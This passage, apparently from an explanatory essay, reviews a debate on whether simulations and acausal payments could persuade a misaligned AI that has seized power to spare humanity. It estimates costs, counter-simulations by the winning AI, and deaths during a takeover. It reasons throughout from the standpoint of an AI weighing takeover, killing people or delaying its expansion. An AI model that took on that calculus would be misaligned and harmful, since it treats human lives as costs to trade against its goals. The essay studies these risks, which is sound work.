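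| Simulations | Planets in each prize | Probability of being simulated, by self-indication | Expected gain, by self-indication | Expected gain, by self-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.1 percent | 19 planets | 19 planets |
| 2,000 | 10 | 67 percent | 6.3 planets | a loss of 1 planet |
| 20,000 | 1 | 95 percent | 0.9 planets | a loss of 1 planet |

An AI that reasons by self-indication should accept all three offers. If it also tends to ignore small chances, as the AI Matolcsi has in mind does, it will reject the first and accept the other two. A causal AI that reasons by self-sampling accepts only the first offer, because it assigns a 0.1 percent probability to being simulated no matter how many simulations there are. Dividing the prize therefore persuades some AIs to accept but causes others to refuse.

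Simulators who don't know which kind of AI they face could toss a coin between one large prize and 2,000 small ones. The first kind would then see an even chance of being simulated, and the second would expect to gain nine planets.

### Simulations run by the winning AI

Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, wrote that "two can play this game". An AI that has wiped out humanity can also simulate societies on the verge of building AI, and these simulations can be short and crude as long as they fool a young AI. Suppose humans have a chance *p* of winning and run *s* simulations when they do. To lower the probability that its younger self is in a human simulation to *p*′, the winning AI needs to run only about *s* · *p*/*p*′ simulations. For example, if humans have one chance in a thousand and would run a million simulations, 100,000 simulations by the AI lower that probability from 99.9 percent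 to about 1 percent. The AI needs far fewer simulations per victory because it wins far more often than humans do.

Matolcsi replied that the AI would also have to outbid what humanity pays the AIs that cooperate. A simulation that pays nothing gives a young AI no reason to harm anyone, because the young AI loses nothing by sparing the simulated humans there. It can ignore such simulations and compare only the human-run ones with base reality, and the odds between those two are still a thousand to one.

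To change its younger self's decision, the winning AI would have to reward it for not sparing humans. Suppose humans win in a tenth of worlds and give away a millionth of their universes as rewards. The AI would then have to give away about 10⁻⁷ of its universe to avoid losing 10⁻⁸. No AI with linear values would do this, though Matolcsi expects humans to, because they value the Earth more. A paperclip maker also can't really reward a copy of itself with planets, because it would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway.

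An AI that mainly wants to survive is different, since it could reward its copies with eternal life. Matolcsi raised this possibility but didn't know how to reason about it. He thought it might keep such an AI from handing the universe to humans, but he expected the AI to spare the Earth anyway because it would give up so little by doing so.

Bushnaq doubted that either side would need to run simulations. He estimated that humanity would have to spend roughly *c*/*p* on simulations and prizes, which is what the budget formula gives when the chance of winning is small and there is no detectable error. He compared the situation to two people fighting over a pie. The weaker one can bargain for a share proportional to their chance of winning, and simulations don't make that share bigger. He had no idea whether humanity's share would keep it alive for a year or a billion years. Greenblatt agreed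 about the bargaining but expected a very small share to be enough.

Soares expected AIs in other branches to make competing offers too, such as two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples here. If such an offer requires the AI to use the Earth, *c* has to include the profit that the AI would forgo. Greenblatt similarly argued that if the sheer number of simulations can sway an AI, everyone else could exploit the same weakness, and the competition would drive up the price until there were no bargains left.

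### Shelters, uploads and gentler takeovers

Greenblatt thought Matolcsi's ten planets per simulation were the wrong unit. He thought the relevant payment was between a billionth and a ten-millionth of a universe, and expected decent results from a total of about a ten-millionth of a universe.

In one exchange he compared the AI's two options. It can take its whole universe, or it can spare humanity, lose less than 10⁻⁸ of that universe and expect to receive 10⁻⁶ of a universe elsewhere. Soares accepted the form of this argument. If humanity survives in one part in X of reality and offers one part in Y of its universe, the offer is worth accepting whenever 1/(X · Y) is more than the fraction of its universe the AI would lose by sparing humanity. Greenblatt then suggested, as a conservative guess, that evolved life of all kinds holds 1 percent of the measure and would spend a millionth of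 its resources on saving others. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁸, which would be barely enough to make up for the loss Matolcsi estimated from a year's delay. Soares was willing to assume the 1 percent for life in general, though not for humanity, but he doubted that aliens would spend a millionth of their resources on strangers rather than on creatures more like themselves.

A smaller delay would leave more of a margin. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025) estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then carry on. Greenblatt estimated that the AI would give up well under a billionth of its resources by doing this. He thought it would probably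 still give up less than a billionth if it also preserved the Earth's environment, and might give up a trillionth if it kept people only as uploads, or computer copies of their minds.

The payments change a great deal with these estimates, even if the AI notices no error in the sample.

| What the AI gives up | *c* | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.001 | *w* = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year, with rival aliens (Matolcsi) | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 universes |
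| Greenblatt's upper figure for physical survival | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | the whole universe |
| A year, without rivals (Ord) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 percent |
| Uploading everyone (Greenblatt) | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 percent |

Even survivors with a billionth of the measure could therefore offer enough in return for uploads, or for a year's delay in a universe without rivals. But Matolcsi would offer much less for uploads than for physical survival, and many people would regard a forced upload as death.

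Some AIs would demand more. An impatient one might consider a month's delay worse than losing a millionth of everything it could ever have. Several AIs racing each other to expand might each lose a large share of their resources by pausing. Greenblatt thought an impatient AI should be more willing to make deals with humans and less interested in taking over, but he found it unclear how impatience would apply to payments in other branches.

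A commenter on the *Notes* objected that even a billionth of the reachable universe is a whole galaxy. Someone who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches buys only peaches, and an AI that slightly prefers a world with humans might likewise prefer the extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, which he thought was a fairly natural motive. The objection is weaker against a payment, because the AI gets more than a galaxy in return.

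Greenblatt was not certain that payment would work. In a later comment, he gave a 75 percent chance that trade would lead AIs to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. His estimate assumed that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody paid more for a different outcome. At Ord's rate, a ten-billionth covers about half a year of delay.

All these amounts assume the AI has already won. Changing how it takes over requires a much larger offer, because a gentler method may make it more likely to lose everything. If sparing people during the takeover lowers its chance of success from 90 to 89 percent, it gives up 1 percent of a universe on average, a million times Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay. The simulators would have to give it 9 percent of their universe if humans win in a tenth of worlds, and ten universes if they win in one in a thousand. Matolcsi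 accepted that his offer wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on a country if that brought it closer to power. He would deduct planets for the people killed, but those planets are worth far less to the AI than a better chance at the universe.

Habryka thought a similar risk would continue after the takeover. During the extra year, somebody might build another hostile AI, or an asteroid might strike while the first AI was still confined to one planet. If this adds even one chance in a million of losing everything, the AI's expected loss is a hundred times Matolcsi's figure for the delay itself. Matolcsi's terms let the AI prevent rival AIs before it does anything else, and he didn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help it win.

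The *Notes* also treats the takeover as a separate danger. Greenblatt estimated that if the AI's later expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Counting all causes, he expected about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs took over. During the takeover, the AI may also be too bad at prediction to work out what distant survivors would offer. If the survivors know that its early actions won't depend on their offer, they have no reason to make one. Greenblatt thought a binding promise made beforehand might solve this, provided that other branches or aliens made similar promises.
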